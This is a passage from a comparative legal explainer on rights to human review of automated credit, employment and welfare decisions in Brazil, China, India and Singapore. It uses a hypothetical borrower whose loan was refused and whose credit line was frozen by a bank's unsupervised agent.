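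A narrower bill on AI and consumers is clearer about who does the reviewing. On 23 June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text that combines three earlier proposals, though this approval did not make it law. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that consumers could appeal against an automated decision, such as a credit analysis, and ask for a person to review it. Companies would also have to explain their criteria on request, but could protect trade secrets.

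If it became law, the consumer bill would give a refused borrower almost exactly what the 2019 veto took away. It would probably do less for job applicants and people who claim benefits, since they are not acting as consumers. Nadia might also have difficulty, because she wanted the loan for her catering van and Brazilian courts don't always treat someone who borrows for a business as a consumer.

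### Nadia's case under the law in force

Nadia has a good argument for a review of the loan refusal, no matter how a court would classify the clerk's confirmation, because Article 20 also covers the score. Almada and Maranhão give a very similar example, in which a human decides whether to grant credit but the applicant can have the underlying score reviewed.

The bank's letter did not mention software, and Article 20 entitles her to information about the criteria and procedures only if she asks for it. If she asks, the bank may keep the model's weights secret, but a proper description of the procedure should show that the model used only one of her two business accounts.

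The result depends on what the bank counts as a review. If it reruns the model on the same data, she will score 584 again. If it includes the second account, she will score 641 and pass the cut-off of 620, even if no human takes part. She could also ask the bank to correct her incomplete data so that the review uses new information.

A human reviewer would matter more if the data the model uses were complete. Suppose Nadia had correctly scored 610 after a bad winter but had since signed a contract to supply a school with lunches. If the model has no field for future contracts, an automated review will leave hers out. She could argue that good faith requires the bank to have a person read it, but the ANPD has issued no rule she could cite.

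The freeze of her existing credit line is easier to classify because no person took part in it. She can request a review, but Article 20 does not require the bank to have anyone on duty at 2 a.m. or to make the agent wait for approval. It also sets no deadline for the review and does not require the bank to restore her credit in the meantime.

Nadia should ask the bank to review both the refusal and the freeze, because Article 20 does not expressly require it to reconsider the freeze if it corrects the refusal. On the plainer reading, the bank could assign the request to the same agent. If that agent relied on the old refusal again and left the credit line frozen, she would have to complain to the ANPD or go to court.

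## China's right to refuse a decision made only by machine

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a consequential decision that software makes alone. A Chinese bank can't answer a refusal by running a second program, as a Brazilian bank may be able to do when asked for a review, because the new decision would also be automated. The PIPL does not specify what the bank must do instead, and this omission causes most of the difficulty with the right.

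### The duties and rights in Article 24

Article 24, in the English translation published by China's National People's Congress, begins with duties that apply to every automated decision using personal information. Organisations must make their decision-making transparent and the results fair, and they may not set unreasonably different prices or other transaction terms for different people. Before the law was passed, some people argued that platforms should not be responsible for their algorithms' decisions because an algorithm is a neutral technology. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) interprets Article 24 as rejecting that defence.

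The word "unreasonably" presumably lets a bank charge a risky borrower more interest, but the bank would struggle to justify charging a loyal customer more because its software predicts that she won't compare offers. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued opinions on AI disputes that cover this practice. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that businesses may be liable if their algorithms offer different terms for the same product without reasonable justification and consumers suffer harm. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the opinions guide courts in applying existing law and carry practical authority, but are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. The claimant must also generally prove that the business was at fault.

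Under the second paragraph of Article 24, an organisation that uses software to choose which advertisements or information to push to someone must also offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse. If Nadia's bank used her spending history to choose which loan advertisements to show her in its app, she could stop them or switch to general ones without having to show that they seriously affected her.

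The third paragraph of Article 24 contains the right to an explanation and the narrower right to refuse. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't list its required contents. Unlike Brazil's Article 20, it has no express exception for trade secrets.

In *Perfection of the Rights Confrontation Mechanism of Automatic Decision-making*, Niu and Chen (2024) interpret "significant impact" narrowly, as a substantive negative effect on a person's rights and duties. On that reading, a refused loan could raise the same problem as in South Korea, because the applicant had no right to the loan.

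Where the right to refuse applies, it is unusually hard to exclude. In a January 2025 review, Baker McKenzie listed no exceptions to China's restrictions on automated decisions. Chinese law has no obvious equivalent of the EU's contract and consent exceptions, so a clause in a bank's loan terms accepting automated decisions probably wouldn't remove the applicant's right to refuse one.

### The assessment before launch

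Article 55 of the PIPL requires an organisation to assess the impact of automated decision-making before it starts and to record the processing. The assessment covers whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects people and how risky it is, and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to that risk. Article 54 also requires regular compliance audits. Detailed audit rules, which took effect on 1 May 2025, focus particularly on companies that process the data of more than 10 million people.

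None of this expressly requires a human decision-maker, but the question about protective measures should lead an assessor to consider one. If a bank names its clerks as the safeguard against a faulty model, the assessor has to decide whether a clerk with 300 files to clear in a day is an effective one. The assessment can therefore protect people who never discover that software refused them, but applicants may never see it. China Justice Observer points out that the law leaves unclear whether organisations must publish their assessments, and to what extent.

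China's ethics-review measures of April 2026 added a different kind of prior check. They require a government-led expert review for some high-risk projects, including those with highly automated decision-making, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The applicant submits technical plans, data sources and contingency plans, and the reviewers have 30 days to decide. Because the reviewers examine the system before it operates, their approval would not count as human involvement in a later decision about a borrower.

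### Refusing compared with asking for a review

A person who asks for a review accepts that software may decide and wants someone or something to check the result. Refusing is an objection to the method, which a person can make even if the result is right. If Nadia's score of 584 were accurate, a review would find nothing to correct, but under Chinese law she could still object to software alone deciding whether she gets a loan. The right to refuse therefore fits the argument from respect better than the argument from accuracy.

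The right to refuse is weaker than a right to review at finding mistakes, because it only changes who decides and doesn't require anyone to examine the earlier decision. A clerk could take over Nadia's application, see 584 on the screen and turn her down again without looking for a missing account. She would then have to argue that the second decision was still automated in substance.

Article 24 is also unclear about when a person can refuse. Its wording fits an applicant who tells the bank in advance that she wants a person to decide, but most people will find out only afterwards, if at all, that software made the decision. The article doesn't specify whether a late refusal cancels the earlier decision or only prevents the next one. Niu and Chen, one of whom works at a Shanghai court, count the lack of procedural remedies among the main defects of Article 24.

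### What a person who refuses receives

The PIPL does not settle whether someone who refuses a solely automated decision gets a fresh decision from a human or simply gets no service. The word "solely" supports a human decision, because the applicant still wants a decision and adding a person would meet the objection. Denying service also makes little sense for anyone the software has already rejected. If the bank's only response to Nadia's refusal is to withdraw from the transaction, she still has no loan and the right has not helped her.

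A bank could cite the marketing paragraph to support the opposite view. There, the legislature required an option that ignores people's personal characteristics, but it specified no alternative for consequential decisions. The bank could add that Article 24 does not oblige anyone to lend, and that a company offering only automated loans has no other service to provide.

Article 16 doesn't directly cover Nadia, the applicant, but it offers her some help. It forbids an organisation from denying someone a product or service because they withhold or withdraw consent to the use of their personal information, unless that use is necessary for the product or service. Nadia isn't withholding consent in this sense, since she wants the bank to use more of her data and have a person look at it. But a court could apply the same reasoning and ask whether the bank needs to let software decide alone in order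 to offer the loan. A bank that employs loan clerks fairly plainly doesn't need to.

An online lender with no loan officers has a better argument. A loan of 2,000 for three months at 12% a year earns 60 in interest, and half an hour of a trained person's time could cost more than that. If every refusal entitled the customer to a human assessment, the lender might stop offering such small loans or charge everyone more for them.

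A human decision may also be worse for some applicants. Menglu Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, notes that conventional credit assessment relied heavily on manual review and struggled to judge small businesses with little financial data. Algorithms can use a wider range of evidence, such as online sales. A trader with a long record on a shopping platform might therefore do better with the software, while one who works mostly in cash and has few digital records has more reason to want a person to decide. The right to refuse lets applicants choose, provided that refusing doesn't end the application.

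The right has some practical use if it is read to mean that an organisation must offer a human decision where it can reasonably provide one. Courts would still have to decide whether a lender can avoid this duty by employing nobody who could make the decision.

### What the national standard adds

China often uses technical standards to add detail to broad statutes. The relevant standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (2025), GB/T 45392-2025, which took effect on 1 October 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it does not bind a bank as the PIPL does. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) describes another standard of the same type as nonmandatory, although that standard turns the law's general principles into operational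 requirements.

The standard divides an automated decision into two stages, each with its own security requirements. In the first, called feature generation, a program processes personal information to produce facts or estimates about someone, such as their occupation or financial position. In the second, a program uses those features to reach a decision. In Nadia's case, the software made its mistake at the first stage, producing an income figure from one account instead of two. A clerk who comes in at the second stage and sees only the score is unlikely to notice the error.

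Clause 7.4 of the standard covers human intervention. It is one of the general requirements for algorithm security, so it is not confined to one industry. Clause 9.3 is about protecting individual rights in decision-making. Further clauses add special requirements for education and professional opportunities, credit and insurance assessments, public services such as eligibility for welfare, and labour relations. A lender following the standard therefore has to read the credit clause together with clause 7.4. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) mentions loan approvals, as well as children, the elderly and workers.

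Ant, Alibaba, Baidu and Douyin helped draft the standard, alongside universities, research bodies and law firms. Its requirements are therefore probably technically workable for large companies. The companies' involvement may also have discouraged requirements they would find expensive, such as paying people to decide individual cases.

The standard can still matter in a dispute. Regulators and outside assessors may use it to supervise and evaluate automated decisions, so a bank that ignores it could face difficult questions in an audit. Under the September 2026 court opinions, judges assessing fault in AI cases should consider what a company did to prevent harm, so a claimant could reasonably offer the standard as evidence of what a careful lender would have done. But because the standard is a recommendation, Nadia cannot rely on clause 7.4 alone to demand a human decision.

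### Government offices and courts

The PIPL has no separate rule on automated decisions by government. Article 33 applies the law to the activities of state bodies, subject to special provisions in the same section, none of which concerns automated decision-making. Xixin Wang (2026), in *China*, therefore concludes that Article 24 applies to public agencies as well as companies. On this reading, a person can demand an explanation from a welfare office and refuse a decision in which no human took part.

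"Automated administrative decision" remains an academic term that no national statute defines, and no statute generally authorises or forbids the practice. According to Xixin Wang, the prevailing view is that agencies may at least partly automate their decisions, and they already do so. The deduction from Article 33 is textually sound, but courts have not tested it because nobody has yet sued the government over such a decision.

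What happens after a person refuses a decision made only by machine matters more when the state is deciding. A borrower who gets no service from one bank can apply to another, but a welfare claimant usually has only one office to go to. If that office treated the refusal as a withdrawn claim, people could lose benefits by using the right. That result would be hard to reconcile with a duty to decide the claim, so the case for a human decision is stronger here than in private lending.

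The rule is firmer for judges. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) limit AI to a supporting role, however far the technology advances. AI may not replace a judge, judges may use its output only for reference, and whoever makes a ruling remains responsible for it. The opinions have applied nationwide since 8 December 2022. They are judicial policy, and no statute specifically governs AI in criminal proceedings. The court reaffirmed AI's supporting role in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

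This rule applies even if a litigant refuses nothing, because a judge must decide from the start. The opinions also give "all users" the right to choose whether to use judicial AI and to stop using it at any time. That right plainly covers judges, and probably litigants using an online court service. It is much less clear that a litigant could stop a judge from consulting the software.

The same opinions encourage courts to use AI to find similar cases, help draft documents and warn when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. A warning may catch an arbitrary judgment. But judges who expect to explain every unusual ruling have a reason to follow the pattern, even though the decision is formally theirs. Nadia's clerk has a similar reason not to override the score.

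### The 2026 ethics and safety guidelines

In May 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists AI ethics, AI agents and humanlike chatbots as three areas of new regulatory activity in July. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes the guidelines as a general reference framework that does not create new rules, and the law firm Morrison Foerster lists them under "non-mandatory guidance".

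The TC260 committee's ethics-safety guidelines for AI applications take a broader view of human oversight than Article 24. One of their nine principles is that humans remain in control, and they name the weakening of human oversight as an ethical risk, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The committee's official interpretation, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), treats human control as a minimum requirement and finance as a key scenario. It asks service providers to guarantee a right to opt out and to set up mechanisms for emergency intervention.

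Emergency intervention could help people before anybody complains, which a right to refuse cannot do. The right to opt out is closer to Article 24 and leaves the same uncertainty, because opting out of a service does not guarantee receiving it from a human. The guidelines also place national interest and social order above individual well-being, so "human control" in them does not simply mean the applicant's control over a decision.

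### Nadia's refusal and her frozen credit

Nadia's strongest claim under the PIPL is to an explanation of the loan refusal, provided a court finds that the refusal affected her seriously enough. The bank would then have to explain how it used the model, even if the clerk's six seconds count as human involvement. Its original letter, which gave only "credit assessment" as the reason, also seems to fall short of the general duty of transparency.

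She can also rely on Article 8, which requires organisations to ensure the quality of personal information so that inaccurate or incomplete data does not harm people. Data that omits the business account closely fits this description. This claim doesn't depend on whether a human took part in the decision, and it addresses the mistake itself, which the right to refuse may leave uncorrected.

Nadia could refuse the loan decision itself only if she persuaded a court that the clerk's confirmation was not real participation. She could then ask for a human decision, but Article 24 would not guarantee one. She should send her statements for both accounts with the request, since a person who sees only the old score may reject her loan again.

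The freeze is a clearer case for refusal, because the agent acted alone and cut off credit she was already using. Article 24 leaves open whether her refusal cancels the agent's decision or only entitles her to a new one. If it cancels the decision, the bank has to reopen the 3,000 credit line until a person decides. Otherwise, the line can stay frozen while she waits for a new decision, for which the law sets no deadline.

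The bank should have considered this situation in its impact assessment before it gave the agent access to customers' accounts. It had set the confirmation step at 5,000 and had nobody on duty at weekends, so its main safeguards could not help anyone with a smaller credit line on a Saturday. The 2026 guidelines suggest an emergency contact who can reverse a freeze, and official opinions of May 2026 deal with agents specifically, but Nadia still has to find out that an agent was involved before she can use her right to refuse. Even if she does, a clerk might open the file on Monday, read the agent's summary and keep the freeze in place. The bank would then argue that a person had made the decision and that her right to refuse no longer applied.

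## India's duties on institutions, with no general right to human review

India gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision, have it explained or have a person review it. Its data protection law puts duties on organisations that hold personal data, and its central bank has set out in some detail how lenders should supervise their models. A refused applicant's position therefore depends largely on which regulator, if any, supervises the organisation that refused them.

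### What the data protection law leaves out

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers wholly or partly automated processing, but it has no equivalent of Brazil's Article 20 or China's Article 24. A person can ask an organisation for a summary of the data it holds about them and how it uses it. They can also have the data corrected or erased, file a complaint, and name someone to exercise these rights if they die. None of these rights obliges the organisation to review a decision. Under the timetable the government published with the implementing rules in November 2025, these rights and most of the Act's duties were due to start in May 2027.

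In 2018, a government-appointed committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, considered giving people a right to object to solely automated decisions and advised against it. The committee reasoned that human reviewers can discriminate too, and that duties on the organisations making the decisions would remove discrimination more effectively. Whether they would depends on what the duties require. The committee's reasoning answers the argument that human review makes decisions more accurate, but not the argument that people should be heard.

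The most useful duty for Nadia is in section 8. An organisation that is likely to use personal data to make a decision affecting someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. This applies whether software or a clerk decides, so it doesn't matter that the clerk spent only six seconds. But section 8 doesn't cover the reasoning behind a decision, so it wouldn't help a caterer with perfect records who was wrongly refused because a model gave too little weight to seasonal income.

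The government can impose further duties on an organisation by designating it a "significant data fiduciary", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risk to people's rights. The organisation must then appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Rule 13 of the 2025 rules requires an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months, with significant findings reported to the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act. The organisation must also check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

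This check may achieve less than it appears to. The rule refers to software for hosting, displaying, storing, sharing and otherwise handling personal data, but doesn't mention scoring people or making decisions about them. The word "rights" could also mean only the rights in the Act, which don't include a right to a human decision. In that case, an algorithm that refuses loans without human involvement wouldn't threaten any of them. An auditor who also considered constitutional rights to equality and privacy would have much more to examine.

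### Is existing law enough?

The government's case for managing without a new law comes from a committee that the electronics ministry set up in July 2025. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concluded that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, information technology and crime can deal with many of the risks. The committee wanted each regulator to govern the uses of AI in its own sector, starting with voluntary measures that could supply evidence for binding rules later. It also accepted that India might need additional rights or obligations if existing regulation proved inadequate.

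India's approach has considerable advantages. The central bank understands lending better than a general AI regulator would. A single right to human review would have to suit a national bank, a hospital and a ten-person company, so it might be too vague or too expensive.

However, the committee's main examples of where existing law applies are deepfakes used to impersonate people and personal data used to train AI without consent, and neither resembles Nadia's problem. Under consumer law, she would generally have to show that the bank's service was deficient or its practice unfair, which is difficult when she doesn't know how it made the decision. A right to review would let her start by showing only that the bank had refused her.

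Relying on sector regulators also leaves some areas uncovered. The committee listed inaccurate data in decisions about someone's future employment as a risk, but private employers have no regulator equivalent to the central bank. Welfare claimants may need a right to human review even more, since people in Telangana who lost food rations after software wrongly flagged them could not apply to another state instead.

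These gaps make a fairly strong case for a limited right to human review of serious refusals, at least in employment and welfare. Such a right could coexist with the duties on institutions.

### Human oversight in the 2025 Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are guidance, so they don't give Nadia a claim against her bank. Their "People First" principle is that humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". The committee recommended human-in-the-loop mechanisms, which make a system wait for a person, at "critical decision points" where appropriate. These are meant to let someone review or override an output before it does harm.

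Nadia's bank could claim to follow this advice already. It had a confirmation step for freezes on credit lines above 5,000 and could say that it regarded only those freezes as critical. The Guidelines set no threshold, but they recommend extra safeguards for high-risk uses in sensitive sectors such as finance, which makes the bank's choice harder to defend.

The committee also recognised that human oversight doesn't always work. In high-speed trading, software acts too quickly for a person to supervise each trade, so the committee suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. The same approach might have helped Nadia more than adding another approver. If the software had stopped the agent from freezing active credit lines over a weekend, her supplier's payment could have gone through even though nobody was on duty.

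The committee proposed that the government and its regulators "require human oversight", especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure, and "mandate" ways for people to complain. The government and regulators would have to turn these proposals into rules before they became binding. The complaint channels should be easy to find, available in several languages and reasonably quick, but the committee did not specify that the person answering a complaint must be able to reverse the decision.

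### The central bank's guidance becomes final

Lenders face more detailed expectations from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, which supervises banks and many other financial firms. On 24 June 2026, the RBI released draft guidance on the risks of using models and invited comments until 24 July (RBI, 2026). It issued the final guidance on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

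An earlier draft from August 2024, RBI's *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, covered only credit models. It would have required their results to be explainable and verifiable, and required lenders to document any decision to override a model for subjective reasons. The June 2026 draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), covers every model that a lender uses, even a spreadsheet for setting loan rates. It has no "solely automated" test, so it still applies when a person is involved in the decision.

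The draft uses "should" throughout, and the RBI's binding Directions prevail if the two conflict. Banks depend on the RBI for their licences, so they will probably treat the guidance as more than advice. Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026) reported that in August the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, had publicly stressed the need for human oversight.

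EconoTimes' summary of the final guidance lists controls that let people override or shut down a system, human checks for anomalies, and measures against automation bias and decision fatigue. These match the June draft. The summary doesn't mention the draft's proposal to give customers the option to switch to a person.

### Reaching a person is different from getting a review

Under paragraph 59 of the draft, lenders whose models interact with customers or other outside users should tell those users that they are dealing with an AI system and explain its limitations. Lenders should also let a customer switch to "human assistance" on request.

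Suppose Nadia asks the bank's chatbot why the bank refused her loan, then asks to speak to a person. A call-centre employee joins the chat, sees "credit assessment" on the screen and repeats it to her. The bank has done what paragraph 59 recommends, but Nadia hasn't had a review, because the paragraph doesn't require the employee to see the evidence or be able to change the result.

Paragraph 59 also might not apply to the model that scored her or the agent that freezes her credit line, because neither interacts with her. In that case, she would effectively have a right to leave the chatbot but not the system that made the decision.

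The draft's provisions on explanations also give Nadia no right to see the explanation for her decision. *A human firmly in the loop* (ThePrint, 2026) reported that lenders would have to explain why a model reached a decision, particularly for loan approvals. Under paragraph 54, lenders set their own thresholds for how explainable a model must be, with higher thresholds for models that significantly affect customers. If a model can't be fully explained, the lender should use extra controls, such as corroborating its outputs before relying on them. This could improve the decision Nadia receives.

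### Oversight inside the bank

Paragraph 60 calls for "robust human oversight" of AI models, including those that make automated decisions. Lenders can have a person approve each decision or supervise the system as it runs, or they can use another arrangement. They should be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, with a kill switch if necessary, and should have people periodically check its outputs and decisions for anomalies.

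A kill switch is useful if a bank's model starts refusing everyone. It is much less useful against an error in one file, because the bank would have to notice the error and then stop the whole model. An override suits that problem better, provided someone is available to use it.

Paragraph 61 adds that oversight should take account of automation bias, over-reliance on models and decision fatigue, which is the loss of care after making many decisions. Nadia's clerk has 300 files to clear. Even an eight-hour day without breaks would allow 96 seconds for each, too little to read two sets of bank statements. The bank could give clerks fewer files, or have them record their own view before they see the score.

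Under paragraph 62, the people doing the work should understand how the model functions and be able to challenge or override its outputs, or escalate their concerns. To meet this standard, the bank must give its clerks more than an override button. Nadia's clerk, for example, would need to know which accounts the model used.

Under paragraph 63, lenders should periodically review their oversight arrangements, including decisions, overrides, incidents and near misses. If a bank's clerks handle 6,000 files a day and override the model 12 times, the 0.2% override rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The bank could find out by having someone re-examine 100 confirmed refusals with all the documents. If five were wrong, the clerks would be missing most of the errors.

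This kind of review could also expose a bad incentive at Nadia's bank, where agreeing with the model is always less work because only overrides need a written justification. The 2024 draft could have reinforced that incentive, since it required documentation for subjective overrides. Paragraph 63 is better because it covers oversight decisions as a whole.

Under the draft, lenders decide how risky each model is and should consider how much autonomy an AI model has. A high-risk model needs approval from the board's risk committee. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint that the RBI should set a uniform high-risk tier for lending and underwriting algorithms. Nadia's case supports this, because her bank might rate the agent as low-risk if it acts alone only on small credit lines, although a small credit line can matter a great deal to a self-employed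 caterer.

### Draft rules for the courts

The RBI's guidance doesn't cover courts. A Supreme Court committee produced draft regulations on AI in courts in June 2026, but they don't yet bind judges. Some courts already had their own rules. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the state's district courts that prohibits using AI to reach findings or decide orders and judgments.

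Even without special AI rules, a litigant has more protection than a loan applicant. The law already requires a judge to decide the case and normally to give reasons, and a higher court can often review the result. Harder cases are likely to arise when software does supporting work, such as translation. If it mistranslates a witness statement, a judge may personally decide the case on the wrong evidence, and an appeal will help only if someone notices the mistake.

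### Nadia's loan and credit line

Nadia's strongest objection to the refusal is that the bank used incomplete data. Once section 8 applies, the bank will have a legal duty to ensure that data used for such a decision is complete. She can ask for a summary of her data, find that the second account is missing and request a correction. If the bank then reruns the model, her score should be 641, but the Act doesn't expressly require the bank to rerun it.

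Under the RBI's guidance, the bank should have tested for incomplete data and given the clerk enough information to challenge the score. The bank is also accountable for the models it buys, so it can't blame the software company. An RBI inspector could criticise the bank on all these points without reopening Nadia's application.

She can also complain to the bank. Under paragraph 25 of the draft, a lender's complaints procedure should cover "consumer facing models", although the bank might argue that a background scoring model isn't one. India's banking complaints system offers another route. RBI's *What's New* lists directions on internal ombudsmen and an Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, both issued in January 2026. An internal ombudsman independently examines complaints that a bank's staff intend to reject, so Nadia might still get a human review.

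The outside ombudsman may be less help with the loan, because the scheme's 2021 predecessor excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgment and a bank could describe almost any refusal that way. Nadia should therefore complain about the missing account rather than ask the ombudsman to decide whether she deserves credit.

The freeze is a clearer failure of oversight. The bank had a pause button, as paragraph 60 recommends, but nobody was there to use it on a Saturday, so the bank would struggle to call its oversight "robust". However, the guidance doesn't specify when an agent must wait for approval. The RBI could tell the bank to staff the dashboard at weekends or lower its 5,000 threshold, but Nadia's 3,000 credit line would stay frozen until the bank dealt with her complaint.

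### The same mistake by an employer

Suppose Nadia gives up on the van and applies for a kitchen manager job at a private hotel company. The company's software estimates experience from salaried jobs, so it ignores her nine years of self-employment and gives her a low score. A recruiter confirms the rejection in six seconds.

No sector regulator supervises the hotel's hiring software, so no rules like those in paragraphs 60 to 63 apply. The 2025 Guidelines recommend human oversight and a way to complain, but the hotel can ignore them without a penalty. It would have to audit its data practices every year only if the government designated it as a significant data fiduciary, which seems unlikely for an ordinary hotel company.

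The data protection law would help her less here than it does at the bank. Her CV is complete and accurate, and the hotel has all of it, so she has no data to correct. The fault is in how the software interprets her experience. Discrimination law might help if the software disadvantaged her because she is a woman, but ignoring self-employment isn't unlawful in itself.

Nadia could write to the hotel and ask for a person to read her application. The manager might agree, especially if the hotel is short of experienced cooks. If the manager refuses, she has no general right to human review that she could enforce, and no regulator is responsible for checking how the recruiter spent those six seconds.

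## Singapore's voluntary guidance and financial supervision

Singapore offers organisations a method for deciding how much human involvement an automated decision needs, but most are free to ignore it. Banks and insurers have less freedom in practice because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has told them how it expects them to manage AI and by when.

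### What the data protection law requires

Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, which is in force, gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision or have a person review one. It regulates the use of personal data, whether or not that use is automated. An organisation generally needs consent, and may use the data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It must also have a process for handling complaints about its compliance with the Act. According to the official text on Singapore Statutes Online, these duties do not bind public agencies, so if a government system stops someone's benefits, that person must rely on other law.

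The most useful duty for Nadia concerns accuracy. The Personal Data Protection Commission's *Advisory Guidelines on Key Concepts in the PDPA* (2017) explains that an organisation must make a reasonable effort to ensure that the data it collects is accurate and complete if it is likely to use the data for a decision affecting the person. The bank could reply that it had collected the statements for both accounts and that only the model's use of them was incomplete. Nadia could answer that the income figure the model calculated was also her personal data, and that it was wrong. The Act recognises "derived" personal data, but the accuracy duty refers to data an organisation collects, so she might lose this argument.

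Nadia can also ask her bank for the data it holds about her and how it has used that data in the past year. One exception covers opinions that an organisation keeps solely for an "evaluative purpose", which includes deciding whether to award, modify or cancel a contract. CNPLaw's *Examining the Exceptions to the Access Obligation* (2021) describes a dispute in which HSBC relied on this exception. HSBC had rejected a man's credit card application, and when he asked for its internal evaluation report, it gave him a copy with some fields blacked out. Nadia's bank might try to withhold her score in the same way, but the exception should not cover the list of accounts it examined, because that list is factual.

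Nadia's right to correct the data has a similar limit, because an organisation need not change an opinion. If it refuses a correction, it must record the request alongside the data, according to the copy of the Act on LawPlayer. A later reviewer could then see that she had reported a second account.

The Act also lets people sue for loss or damage they suffer "directly" because an organisation broke certain provisions of the Act, including the accuracy duty. *Getting There 'Directly'* (Wong and Yeo, 2023) examines this right of action. Nadia might claim for catering jobs she lost because she had no van. The bounced payment would be harder to claim for, since it came three weeks after the refusal and the agent had also relied on a late phone bill.

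### In, over or out of the loop

Singapore's general advice on human involvement is in PDPC's voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), first published in 2019. It describes three approaches. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human *over* the loop, a person supervises the software and can take control. With a human *out of* the loop, the software acts and nobody can override it.

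An organisation chooses the level of human oversight by estimating how likely a decision is to harm the person it concerns and how severe that harm would be. Each estimate can be low or high, giving a two-by-two grid. In the framework's example, an online shop recommends food to its customers. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop.

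The framework does not set a percentage at which a probability counts as high. It recommends considering other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could usefully take part.

### The loan example on the grid

Suppose Nadia's bank re-examines 1,000 refusals and finds that 40 of the applicants, or 4%, should have received loans. If 60 of the 1,000 were self-employed people with several accounts, like Nadia, and 30 of the errors were among them, the error rate would be 50% for that group and about 1% for everyone else. The framework does not specify how finely to divide the applicants, although that choice could move Nadia to a different box.

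The harm is also fairly severe. A caterer who can't replace her van may lose work, and PDPC notes that a poor credit rating can lead similar lenders to refuse the same person. It adds that such a refusal may be reversible if the applicant provides more evidence, but Nadia couldn't tell from her letter what evidence was missing. For applicants like her, the grid therefore suggests keeping a human in the loop.

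On paper, the bank had a human in the loop, because the clerk had to confirm the refusal. The PDPC says that software used this way must provide enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights, but the clerk saw only a score, a cut-off and the word "decline". A better arrangement might send the 60 complicated files to someone with time to read the statements and have staff supervise the other 940 decisions as a group. That would take far less time than reading all 1,000 files carefully.

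The bank chose a human-over-the-loop approach for the freeze, giving a risk team a pause button. But nobody was on duty at weekends, so the human was effectively out of the loop when the agent froze Nadia's credit line.

The 5,000 threshold for human approval is also a poor measure of severity, because it may track how much the bank could lose, while the grid concerns harm to the person affected. It was also feasible to wait for approval, since a freeze on a 3,000 credit line could usually wait until Monday.

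The framework also suggests that organisations consider letting people opt out of AI, depending on the risk, the cost and whether there is another way to decide. It suggests that organisations that don't offer an opt-out consider offering a review. PDPC regards human review as reasonable where a fully autonomous decision may have a material effect, and the freeze fits that description well. The bank could argue that the advice did not cover the loan refusal because the clerk's click meant the decision was not fully autonomous.

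### The central bank's principles and guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018. They recommend that financial firms give customers a way to ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review. Firms should also consider relevant extra information from the customer, such as Nadia's second set of statements, once they have verified it. The principles are guidance and do not expressly require a human reviewer.

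MAS proposed more detailed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025, to complement FEAT, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks. As of December 2026, the guidelines have not taken effect. Firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028.

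The later date, October 2028, matters most for human oversight. The 2025 proposal included human oversight among the controls that firms should apply over an AI system's life cycle, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists those controls under that date. A bank could therefore probably meet the first deadline by giving its board clear responsibilities and setting up a risk management system, even if its clerks still spent six seconds on each file.

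Like the RBI's guidance in India, the guidelines make firms accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

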